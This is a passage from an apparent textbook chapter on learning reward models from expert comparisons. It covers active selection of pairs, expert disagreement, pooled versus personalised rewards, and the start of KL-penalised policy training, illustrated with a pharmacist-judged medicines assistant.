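The number of comparisons an expert needs to make can depend heavily on which pairs the expert sees. After twenty comparisons, the hospital pharmacist's length weight still has a standard error of 1.02. Reducing it to 0.25 would take about 310 more comparisons with pairs of the same two kinds, or more than ten hours at two minutes each. If he instead compared equally accurate answers that differ in length by a hundred words, about 76 would be enough. Both estimates assume that the fitted weights are right.

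Active learning means using the current model to decide which examples to label next. In each round, the builder gathers several answers to each query, scores the possible pairs by some rule, sends the highest-scoring pairs to the expert, and refits the weights.

### Five selection rules

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare eight selection rules. Five of them cover the main ideas:

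- **Random choice** gives every pair in the pool the same chance. It needs no model, and the labelled pairs remain a fair sample of the pool.
- **Entropy** takes the pairs whose predicted probability p is closest to ½. It favours the closest calls.
- **Largest predicted difference** takes the pairs with the largest |θ·z|, where z is the difference in features. It favours pairs of one answer that the model scores very high and one that it scores very low.
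- **The determinant of the feature-difference matrix**, |Σ zzᵀ|, is largest for pairs that differ a lot and in many directions. It takes no account of what the expert is likely to choose.
- **D-optimality** maximises |Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ|, the determinant of the Fisher information. It also favours large and varied differences, but gives less credit to a pair as the choice becomes more predictable.

The determinant matters because the weights that remain plausible after fitting fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√|F|, so the D-optimal pairs shrink it the most. A-optimality instead minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimality minimises the largest variance of any prediction. Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimality because it doesn't require inverting F or listing the predictions that matter.

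### Choosing the twenty-first comparison

One more label on a pair with difference z multiplies the determinant of F by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀF⁻¹z

Here zᵀF⁻¹z is the variance of the predicted difference in reward. The table applies this to four pairs that the hospital pharmacist could judge next, using his fitted weights of 1.386 for accuracy and 0.981 for length. The last column leaves out the factor p(1 − p).

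| Difference in (accuracy, length) | Predicted choice | p(1 − p) | Variance of predicted difference | Fisher determinant multiplied by | Feature-difference determinant multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 60% | 0.240 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 0.198 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| (1, 1) | 91% | 0.078 | 2.92 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| (3, 3) | 99.9% | 0.0008 | 26.25 | 1.02 | 5.50 |

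Selecting by entropy chooses (1, −1), the pair for which the expert's judgment is hardest to predict. But the expert has already judged ten such pairs, and an eleventh would add little. It would leave the standard error of the accuracy weight at exactly 0.79, because only the equal-length pairs determine that weight.

D-optimality selects (1, 1), in which the more accurate answer is also the longer one. The expert's choice is fairly predictable, so p(1 − p) is only a third as large as for (1, −1). But he has never judged such a pair, and the variance of the predicted difference is seven times as large. One label shrinks the area of the ellipse by about 10%, compared with 5% for (1, −1).

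The pair (3, 3), in which one answer has three more accuracy points and 300 more words, ranks highest by both predicted difference and the feature-difference determinant. But if the model is roughly right, the pharmacist is almost certain to choose that answer, so the label would add almost no information. For pairs in which accuracy and length differ in equal proportion, the gain from one label peaks when the predicted probability of choosing one answer is about 92%, which is almost exactly the prediction for (1, 1).

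The (1, 1) pair has only a small lead over the (0, 1) pair. If the (1, 1) pair took the expert 15% longer to judge, the (0, 1) pair would give more information per minute. Kaufmann and colleagues list a query's cost and simplicity among the factors, besides uncertainty, that a selection rule may need to consider.

### From one pair to a batch

Experts usually label a batch of pairs before anyone refits the model. The fifty pairs that score best individually may not make the best batch, because they could be near copies of each other. A second label on (1, 1) multiplies the determinant by only 1.19, and a third by 1.16. D-optimality accounts for this redundancy if the builder computes the determinant for the whole batch, but a program can't try every way to choose 500 pairs from 20,000.

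Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start by giving every candidate pair a weight of 1, calculate how fast the determinant would fall as each weight is reduced, and keep the pairs for which it would fall fastest. Each pair's score is this rate, which is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀF⁻¹z, with F computed from the whole pool. Two identical pairs get the same score, so the shortcut can select both. The paper also suggests sampling pairs with probability proportional to their scores, which makes this less likely.

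The builder can also add the information from earlier labels to F, so that a new batch fills gaps in the old data. Shen and colleagues call this past-aware D-optimality. With 2,048 features and 500 labels, the determinant of F is zero whichever pairs the builder chooses. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, as the ridge penalty does, makes the determinant positive.

### The experiments in *Reviving The Classics*

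Besides random choice and the other four rules above, Shen and colleagues tested past-aware D-optimality and two methods that are more elaborate. Coreset chooses a small set of pairs that should give nearly the same fit as the full pool. BatchBALD uses a Bayesian model to choose the batch whose labels should reveal the most about the model's parameters.

As in *Reusing Embeddings*, the queries came from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, three language models wrote ten answers to each query, and existing reward models chose between the answers in place of people.

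The reward model was a three-layer network that took joint embeddings of the query and answer as input. Its score was a weighted sum of the 64 outputs of its last hidden layer. Shen and colleagues applied the feature-based rules to these outputs as if they were fixed features of a linear reward. In each round they drew 500 queries, formed about 20,000 candidate pairs, labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them, and retrained the whole network. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

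For the test, each language model wrote 500 answers to each of 2,000 new queries. Shen and colleagues used the reward model that had supplied the labels to judge how well the learned reward ranked these answers and how good its top choice was. Both versions of D-optimality did better than the other rules on both datasets. Their results also varied less between seeds, while several other rules were unstable from one round to the next.

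D-optimality worked better with smaller batches, probably because the network's features and predictions were more up to date when the rule selected each pair. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so frequent retraining is practical. Doubling the number of queries per round or the width of the network made little difference.

In a smaller simulation with two features, entropy chose pairs of points with similar rewards, much as random choice did. D-optimality often compared many different points with the same one, which served as an anchor. Under D-optimality, the pharmacist in the medicines system might compare one standard answer with a dozen alternatives.

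Using reward models in place of people probably makes these results look better than they would with a pharmacist's labels, partly because a reward model's standard doesn't change over thousands of comparisons.

### Comparing answers to different queries

So far, both answers in each pair have replied to the same query. The builder could also show the pharmacist an answer to the lisinopril question beside an answer about hay fever tablets, and ask which one serves its patient better. The difference in reward is then

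r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) = θ·(φ(x₁, y₁) − φ(x₂, y₂))

When an expert compares answers to different queries, any part of the reward that depends only on the query, c(x), contributes c(x₁) − c(x₂) instead of cancelling. These comparisons can therefore put the scores for different queries on one scale, up to a single constant. If the pharmacist also marks a few answers as barely good enough to send, the health service can use their scores to set its threshold.

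These comparisons also give the builder far more pairs to choose from. Five hundred queries with ten answers each give 22,500 pairs within queries and more than 12 million across them. In most of Shen and colleagues' experiments, allowing comparisons across queries improved the reward model for the same number of labels, whichever rule was used to choose the pairs. The improvement was largest when pairs were chosen by entropy, probably because two answers to the same query with nearly equal scores are often nearly the same answer, while answers to different queries can have equal scores and very different features.

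A reward model can easily compare answers to two different queries because it scores each answer, but the pharmacist may find the comparison odd. If she prefers the answer about lisinopril because a mistake there could put someone in hospital, her choice reflects the importance of the query rather than the quality of the answer. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward may change so abruptly between queries that what the model learns from one does not help with another. The builder could start with closely related queries, such as two questions about painkillers and blood pressure.

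### Estimating the weights or finding the winner

D-optimality tries to estimate every weight precisely, and a builder who only wants to know which answer is better may not need that. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the following argument. Suppose the predicted difference in reward is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second pair could still go either way. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

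w(z) − |θ·z|

where w(z) is the margin of error, here 2 and 0.5. The rule therefore favours pairs that are both uncertain and close.

Suppose there are 100 features, each pair tests one of them, and every true weight is 1 except for one that is 0.1. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of 10,000 labels to find the winner of every pair. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 200, ignoring constants and logarithms, because it soon stops requesting labels for the 99 pairs that test features with weight 1.

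Zhao and Jun tested their rule on people's recorded choices in Anthropic's data. They used a linear reward on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings, which is very close to the reward in the medicines system. They chose queries in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. With D-optimality, the reward predicted new choices well at first but then improved little. With entropy, it improved slowly at first but eventually became about as accurate as with the new rule, which did best overall. Zhao and Jun also used the rewards to pick the best of eight new answers. Their rule again did best according to two reward models, but its lead over D-optimality was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

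Choosing queries by entropy can also fail badly. In a simulation with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun gave 40 of them small reward differences and made their features differ mostly along one shared direction. The entropy rule mostly selected these pairs for labeling, so the winners of many easy pairs remained uncertain. It did far worse than every other rule, including random choice.

For a few hundred labels, D-optimality is a reasonable choice, and the builder can favor close comparisons once the main weights are fairly certain. The precision of D-optimality is also more useful if the reward will train a policy rather than only rank answers.

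### How much active choice saves

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest savings. Its method generates sixteen answers to each query and adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. Each network estimates the probability that one answer in a pair is preferred to the other, and the method requests feedback on the pair for which these estimates vary most. For a query about the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

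Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to train a policy that matched one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Some of this gain comes from updating the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, which helped even without the ensemble. The choices were simulated using probabilities from a larger reward model. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels, but they are extrapolating from much smaller experiments.

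Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that choosing queries actively gave no consistent improvement over random choice and made each round take about 20 times as long. They used AI judges and policies of up to seven billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their selection rule first picked queries on which the policy's answers were most varied, and then pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Active choice did seem to prevent some training runs from collapsing. In one setting, the average score on general ability tests fell by 9.6 points with random choice and stayed level with active choice, although the random runs varied enormously.

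This result is little evidence about D-optimality, because choosing the pair with the largest predicted difference also worked poorly in the two-feature example. The extra computing time is not a serious obstacle for a linear reward on stored embeddings, because scoring thousands of pairs takes little compute. But Oh and colleagues' explanation could apply more widely. If a language model's answers already vary in useful ways, a random sample of them may contain most of the information the builder needs.

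Results with human labels are mixed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods on crowd workers' preferences between recordings of simulated control tasks. None of the methods did better by selecting queries actively than by selecting them at random, and none predicted the workers' preferences well.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used archived votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They combined 32 to 512 human votes with 256 to 1,024 labels from a language-model judge, using selection rules to choose which pairs the judge labelled. They measured how far the policy implied by each learned reward was from one based on separate human votes.

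| Selection rule | Policy error (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing queries by D-optimality halved the policy error relative to choosing them at random, but the resulting reward model predicted human choices no better. Choosing by entropy did worse than collecting no new labels. The reward had only two features, which may explain why no selection rule led to much more accurate predictions than the others.

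Du and colleagues' rule addresses a risk of using a model as the judge in place of the expert. Suppose the judge overrates long answers to questions about drug interactions and underrates long answers to other questions, so that the errors cancel in a random sample. If most of the selected questions are about interactions, the errors no longer cancel. The rule therefore gives less weight to pairs on which the judge's bias and the human reward would have similar effects. Adding this adjustment to the rule reduced the policy error by 29%.

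### Poor features, unreliable labels and fair tests

Every rule except random choice depends on a model that has little data at the start. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods based on optimal design often rely on local approximations to the reward model. If the first few labels give a bad estimate of p, D-optimality can choose the wrong pairs. Shen and colleagues say that their approach needs informative embeddings. Du and colleagues show in a simulation that a poor representation can reverse the ranking of two rules. Their own rule did worse than the simpler one when they had little past data for learning the judge's bias, and overtook it when they had about twice as many past examples as new labels.

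The builder can reduce this risk by choosing the first batch at random and including some random pairs in every later batch. If φ has no feature for kidney function, no rule will select answers because they differ in it. But random pairs will sometimes include such answers, and the pharmacist's unexpected choices may reveal that the feature is missing. Frozen embeddings also help because the features stay the same between rounds.

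Another objection is that experts may be least reliable on the pairs whose predicted preference is uncertain. The Bradley-Terry model already predicts inconsistent choices when two answers are nearly equal, and the factor p(1 − p) accounts for these but not for a tired expert's random clicks. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different selection rules will perform similarly when labels are very noisy.

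Random clicks can change which pair is best to show the expert. Suppose the hospital pharmacist clicks at random on one pair in five, whatever the pair, and the model allows for this. The information in a (1, −1) label falls by 37%, but the information in a (1, 1) label falls by 64%, because a surprising choice could now be a careless click. The three pairs then multiply the determinant by 1.06 for (1, −1), 1.12 for (0, 1) and 1.08 for (1, 1), so (0, 1) becomes the best choice. If he clicked at random only on close calls such as (1, −1), that pair would lose value instead. The builder can check which pattern his clicks follow by showing him some close pairs and some easy pairs twice, and comparing how often he changes his mind on each kind.

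Selected pairs also make a poor test set. A reward model that predicts 60% of the experts' choices on close calls might predict 85% on ordinary pairs, so its accuracy on the selected pairs is not a reliable estimate of its accuracy in use. The simplest solution is to set aside a random sample before selection begins and never fit the model to it. With 100 such pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

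The builder can sometimes choose test pairs actively too, if the method records each pair's chance of selection. A pair with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times in the average, which corrects for the pairs left out. Weighting cannot correct for a rule that always takes the highest-scoring pairs, because all other pairs then have no chance of selection. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports that an adaptive design for evaluation needed 37–48% fewer Arena votes than random choice to reach equally precise estimates.

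Selection affects the fitted weights less than it affects the test. If the expert follows the Bradley-Terry model, choosing pairs by their features does not bias the estimates in large samples. If she doesn't, the fit depends on which pairs she sees, as in the cycle of preferences between answers A, B and C. The usual guarantees also assume that earlier labels did not influence the choice of later pairs. The version of Zhao and Jun's method that has a proof therefore requires the expert to label all the pairs from its main rounds a second time, which roughly doubles her work.

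## Fitting the reward when experts disagree

The first pharmacist takes off half a point for every hundred words. The hospital pharmacist seems to add nearly a point, but this estimate comes from twenty comparisons and is so uncertain that the two may not disagree at all. If they do disagree, a reward fitted to their pooled comparisons may match neither of them. The right alternative to pooling depends on why their labels conflict.

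### Slips, knowledge and values

An expert sometimes gives the wrong label by mistake, because she misread an answer or clicked the wrong button. Experts also differ in what they know. One pharmacist may remember that ibuprofen with lisinopril is harder on the kidneys if the patient also takes a diuretic, and another may not. Experts who know the same facts may still want different things from an answer, such as brevity, so that patients will finish it, or coverage of rare risks. Collecting more labels will average out the mistakes, but it won't determine which of two values the system should follow.

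A builder can separate slips from lasting disagreement by having experts label the same pair twice. Suppose half of a large group of experts give length a weight of 2 per hundred words and the other half give it −2. The builder shows them two answers that differ only in length, by a hundred words. Experts who like length pick the longer one 88% of the time, and the others pick it 12% of the time. An expert who sees the pair twice contradicts herself 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, while two experts picked at random disagree 50% of the time. If nobody cared about length and everyone chose at random, both rates would be 50%. Half of all labels favour the longer answer in either case, so the builder can't tell the two cases apart from the totals alone.

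*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the gap between the two rates measures persistent disagreement and equals twice the variance, across experts, of the probability of choosing the first answer. Even a modest number of repeats is informative. With 100 repeated pairs, the margin of error on a self-contradiction rate of 21% is about eight percentage points.

The second showing should come much later and in the opposite order, so that the expert doesn't simply repeat the click she remembers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with people who rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But agreement between people on overall similarity was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These raters had fairly stable standards that differed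 from person to person.

An expert who changes an answer may have had no settled view to begin with, rather than having made a slip. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classified 44 inconsistencies in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and attributed 14 of them to preferences that people constructed while answering. The builder can also ask experts to check their own reasons. In data that *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed, annotators reread their earlier labels and explanations, and a label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer thought the explanation made sense.

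Repeating the question does not resolve disagreements caused by differences in knowledge or values. To tell these two causes apart, the builder can show both pharmacists the same page of a reference work and ask again. If they now agree, one of them had lacked a fact. If they still disagree, the builder should ask for their reasons.

### How far specialists agree

Part of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, records whether physicians thought an answer met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 of these marks from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two physicians marking at random with the same overall pass rate of 77% would disagree about 35% of the time, so the real physicians agreed only moderately more than chance.

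Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% combines real differences in answer quality, physicians' differing views of particular answers, and slips. No physician graded a case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas can't tell how much of it comes from slips. They cite a study in which pathologists reread the same biopsies and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis on only 53% of borderline cases, which suggests that slips and wavering could account for a large part of the remaining variation.

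Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the query was ambiguous or left out relevant context, 13.4% where the query was complete but medical knowledge was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The builder of the medicines system can therefore reduce some disagreement by adding the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines to the query before the pharmacists judge the answers. The gain may be small, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

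Agreement was much worse in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers on eight qualities after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters or noise, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Disagreement was among the largest on answers about suicide and hallucinations, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

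The lowest figure was for whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. She said in an interview that she gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They were applying different standards, not making mistakes. Asking raters to compare answers would remove some of this disagreement, because a rater who marks every answer low can still agree with the others about which of two is better.

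Other studies found higher agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 for a factor called Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. Experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) had a median reliability of 0.53 for empathy and 0.28 for fluency. Because agreement varies so much between qualities, the builder should measure it separately for each one.

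### What a pooled fit computes

Suppose the builder ignores who gave each label and fits one reward to the experts whose length weights are 2 and −2. Together they pick the longer answer 50% of the time, so the fitted length weight is zero. This reward predicts each expert's choices no better than chance, although the expert's own weight would predict them 88% of the time.

The pooled weight generally differs from the average of the experts' weights. If three quarters of the experts have a weight of 2 and a quarter have −2, the average is 1. Pairs that differ by a hundred words give a pooled weight of 0.80, and pairs that differ by two hundred give 0.53. A strong preference can't push a choice rate above 100%, so larger differences add little evidence.

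*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the expert's identity, her mood or the instructions she received. The paper proves that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled labels with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward that can give each answer any score.

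This follows from setting the gradient to zero. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the observed one, apart from a small adjustment for the ridge penalty. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the answer with the higher observed win rate must have the higher score.

Borda counts can override a majority. Suppose 60% of experts rank three new answers D, E, F and 40% rank them E, F, D. D wins 60% of comparisons against each of the others. E wins 40% against D and 100% against F, for an average of 70%. The pooled reward therefore puts E first, although most experts prefer D. The majority could put D first by falsely reporting the order D, F, E, which lowers E's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that experts may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

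The pooled ranking can also differ from the ranking by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, while the information matters enormously to the few who need a grant. Answers that mention grants have the higher average reward, but the pooled ranking places them lower. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. In general, no method can recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone, even from unlimited comparisons. It can be recovered from ratings if the experts use the scale in the same way.

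A linear reward has a further problem, because it can't give each answer any score it likes. Suppose every expert values a warning at 1 point. Of these experts, 70% value each hundred words at 3 points and 30% at −3, and they always choose the answer they value more. The data contain two kinds of pair:

| Difference in (warning, length) | Experts who prefer the first answer | What the fit requires |
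|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 70% | θ₂ = 0.85 |
| (1, 2) | 70% | θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0.85 |

The solution is θ₁ = −0.85, so the pooled reward penalises warnings that every expert wants. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear Bradley-Terry fit can contradict a unanimous preference even when every expert has ranked every answer, and constructs a voting rule that avoids this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns a linear reward with fewer such contradictions than the usual fit.

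Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how to detect hidden context. Their model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of one number, and they calculate what share of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves. In Anthropic's data, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A low share is a reason to look for a cause, but it doesn't identify the cause, since one person's inconsistent choices also widen the distributions.

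The distributions can make a reward more cautious too. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward fitted to the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced this to 13.4% in the best version by scoring each answer on the bottom 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Shared features and personal weights

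If the builder knows who gave each label, the simplest alternative to pooling is a separate logistic regression for each expert. This works for three features and a few dozen comparisons, but not for an embedding with thousands of numbers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose to learn a short list of features from everybody's choices and give each person h their own weights on it:

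r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y)·w_h

They call this a reward-feature model. Fitting it takes two stages:

1. In training, a language model with d outputs computes φ, and each rater has a list of d weights. Gradient descent adjusts φ and all the weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over all comparisons, with w_h as the weights for rater h's choices.
2. When a new person arrives, φ stays fixed and only the new w_h has to be fitted to that person's comparisons. This is the logistic regression from earlier sections.

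As with the low-rank rewards, the loss is not convex in the first stage but is convex in the second. Raters don't have to explain what they care about. If d is too small, the features can't express all the ways people differ. If it is too large, the model can behave like a separate reward for each rater, with features that are useless for a new person. LoRe shares features across raters in nearly the same way, but also requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one.

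### More raters or more comparisons

Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population of users. With m raters who each judge n pairs, and with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap for a fixed model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is the variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V₂ is the variance between raters' average losses. Collecting more comparisons from each rater reduces only the effect of V₁, whereas adding raters reduces the effect of both. For large m, the bound shrinks as 1/√m.

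The table shows the bound for V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and 95% confidence.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 10 | unlimited | 0.273 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

For a fixed number of labels, the bound is lowest when each label comes from a newly sampled rater. When the builder picks the best model from a large class, the bound grows with the logarithm of the class's size, but its dependence on m and n stays the same.

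The builder should not take the advice about one label per rater literally. A single comparison gives almost no information about a person's own weights, so it can't show how people differ along the learned features. Barreto and colleagues' way of applying the bound to new users assumes that each new user supplies enough comparisons to fit w_h. Many raters with a few dozen comparisons each would be a sensible compromise. The bound also treats the raters as a sample from a larger population. If a clinic only wants to reproduce the judgement of its own five pharmacists, it doesn't need to generalise to other raters, and more comparisons from each of the five remain useful.

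### Tests of the reward-feature model

For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. They defined 13 features of a query and answer, such as length, the share of adverbs, and the share of the answer's words that also appear in the query. Each user liked or disliked each feature and always chose the answer with the higher total. Sixty of these users labelled about 61,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of language-model answers. The reward-feature model, which used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, was not given the 13 features and had to learn 32 of its own.

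The test was to predict the choices of 500 new users after ten comparisons from each.

| Reward model | Choices predicted |
|---|---|
| One pooled reward for everybody | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward with a new final layer for each user | 62.9% |
| Frozen Gemma, small network with three hidden layers | 55.4% |
| Frozen Gemma, small network with five hidden layers | 52.4% |
| Reward-feature model | 70.5% |

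Fitting personal weights to the pooled reward's features hardly helped. Barreto and colleagues conclude that training on pooled labels doesn't preserve the distinctions on which people differ. Opposing tastes cancelling during training, as with the length weights of 2 and −2, could explain this. But using the pooled features also meant fitting 1,024 weights per user from ten comparisons, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model, which may explain some of the gap.

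The reward-feature model predicted 54.8% of choices after one comparison, 58.9% after five, 76.6% after thirty and 79.0% after ninety. With five comparisons or fewer, it was worse than the pooled reward. The builder can reduce this shortfall by setting the ridge penalty to pull a new person's weights towards the existing raters' average.

With the user's ten choices in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did about as well as guessing, partly because a taste for adverbs has little to do with how these models judge quality. For a user who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, they predicted 62–64% of choices correctly, but Gemini did no better with the ten examples than without them. Barreto and colleagues also compared their model with variational preference learning, which compresses a user's past choices into a latent vector. On raters who had already taken part in training,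 the two methods were about equally accurate, at 61.6% and 61.5%.

These users were simulated and made no mistakes. A pharmacist who sometimes clicks at random would need more than thirty comparisons to reach the same accuracy. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the raters and held out each in turn as the new user. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled reward in most cases. But the test included only pairs on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the advantage on ordinary queries would probably be smaller.

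### Whose weights to use

Once the builder has weights for each expert, someone still has to decide which weights to use to score the answers. The health service can average them, use different weights for different people, or use the weights of the experts who know most about the question.

Averaging is the right choice if the experts differ mainly because of careless errors, and it gives the service one standard that it can publish and check. Averaging the fitted weights is usually better than pooling the labels. A pooled fit gives a pharmacist who made 300 comparisons three times the influence of one who made 100. It can also reverse a preference that all the experts share, which an average of linear rewards can't do, because if θ_h·z is positive for every expert, the average is positive too. In the example with the warnings, the averaged weights are 1 for a warning and 1.2 for each hundred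 words. Experts who choose more consistently have larger fitted weights and would dominate the average, so the builder may want to scale each expert's weight vector to the same length first.

If the experts differ in values, though, the average can be a compromise that none of them would defend. Jafari and colleagues make this objection to averaging the psychiatrists' ratings. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% dissatisfied, and giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

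Personal weights avoid that compromise and let a system serve people with rare tastes. They suit length and tone, where the patient who reads the answer is the best judge. But they are dangerous for facts, because a patient who dislikes warnings could get a reward model that marks down the warning about ibuprofen. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that personal rewards may encourage flattery and echo chambers, and they recommend rules for data collection that distinguish differences of taste from denial of facts. They also suggest using the reward only to choose among answers from a language model that is already accurate, so it mostly affects style. This protection depends on the language model being right about medicines.

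Deference makes most sense when experts disagree because some know more than others. If one pharmacist knows about the added risk from a diuretic and four do not, averaging their labels makes the reward worse. But it is hard to identify who knows more. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians graded differently within their own specialty, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician was assigned. A more direct method is to include some pairs with a known correct choice and give more weight to the experts who get them right. However, knowing more about kidneys doesn't make a pharmacist a better judge of how much a patient wants to read, and deference doesn't help us choose between psychiatrists who have similar training but different principles.

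A linear reward can use different people's weights for different features. The builder can take the weights for accuracy and warnings from the best-informed pharmacists and use them for everyone, while fitting the weights for length and tone to each patient. The builder then has to decide which weights everyone should share and which to fit to each patient. Experts may disagree about that too, as the psychiatrists did about reminders that the user is talking to an AI.

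## Training a language model on the learned reward

Once the weights are fitted, the builder can score any answer and train a language model to write answers that score well. The hospital pharmacist's fitted weights were 1.386 for each accuracy point and 0.981 for each hundred words. The length weight is very uncertain, but training uses it as if it were exact.

### The reward model inside a transformer

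Most language models are transformers, networks that compute a hidden state at each token from that token and all the earlier ones. To make a reward model, the builder replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The hidden state at the last token is φ(x, y), and the new layer's weights are θ. In Lambert's example code, the layer also adds a constant, which cancels when two rewards are compared.

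In a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, θ has 4,096 weights, while the network that computes φ may have billions. Builders usually train both. The loss is then no longer convex, so two training runs can end with different rewards. Standard errors from the Fisher information are then too small, because they account for uncertainty in θ but not in φ.

A network of this size can also memorise its comparisons, so builders usually make only one pass through the data, according to Lambert. Pairs taken from one ranking share the same query and answers. If the builder shuffles these pairs into the rest of the data, the network trains on the same answers repeatedly and overfits. OpenAI's InstructGPT team therefore put all the pairs from a ranking in one batch and averaged their losses.

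Training fits the reward model's score only at the last token, so its scores at earlier tokens mean very little. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons, keeping a tenth for testing. An eight-billion-parameter model picked the preferred answer in 90.3% of test pairs when it read both answers in full, but in only 52.0% when it read the first half of each. Nikulkov then added two penalties to the loss, one pulling each token's score towards the next token's score and the other pulling it towards the final score. Accuracy rose to 74.3% on half-answers and stayed at about 90% on full answers. A builder could use such scores to look for the sentence where a draft about ibuprofen goes wrong.

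### The penalised objective

Training looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over queries,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For one query, leaving x out of the notation, this is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

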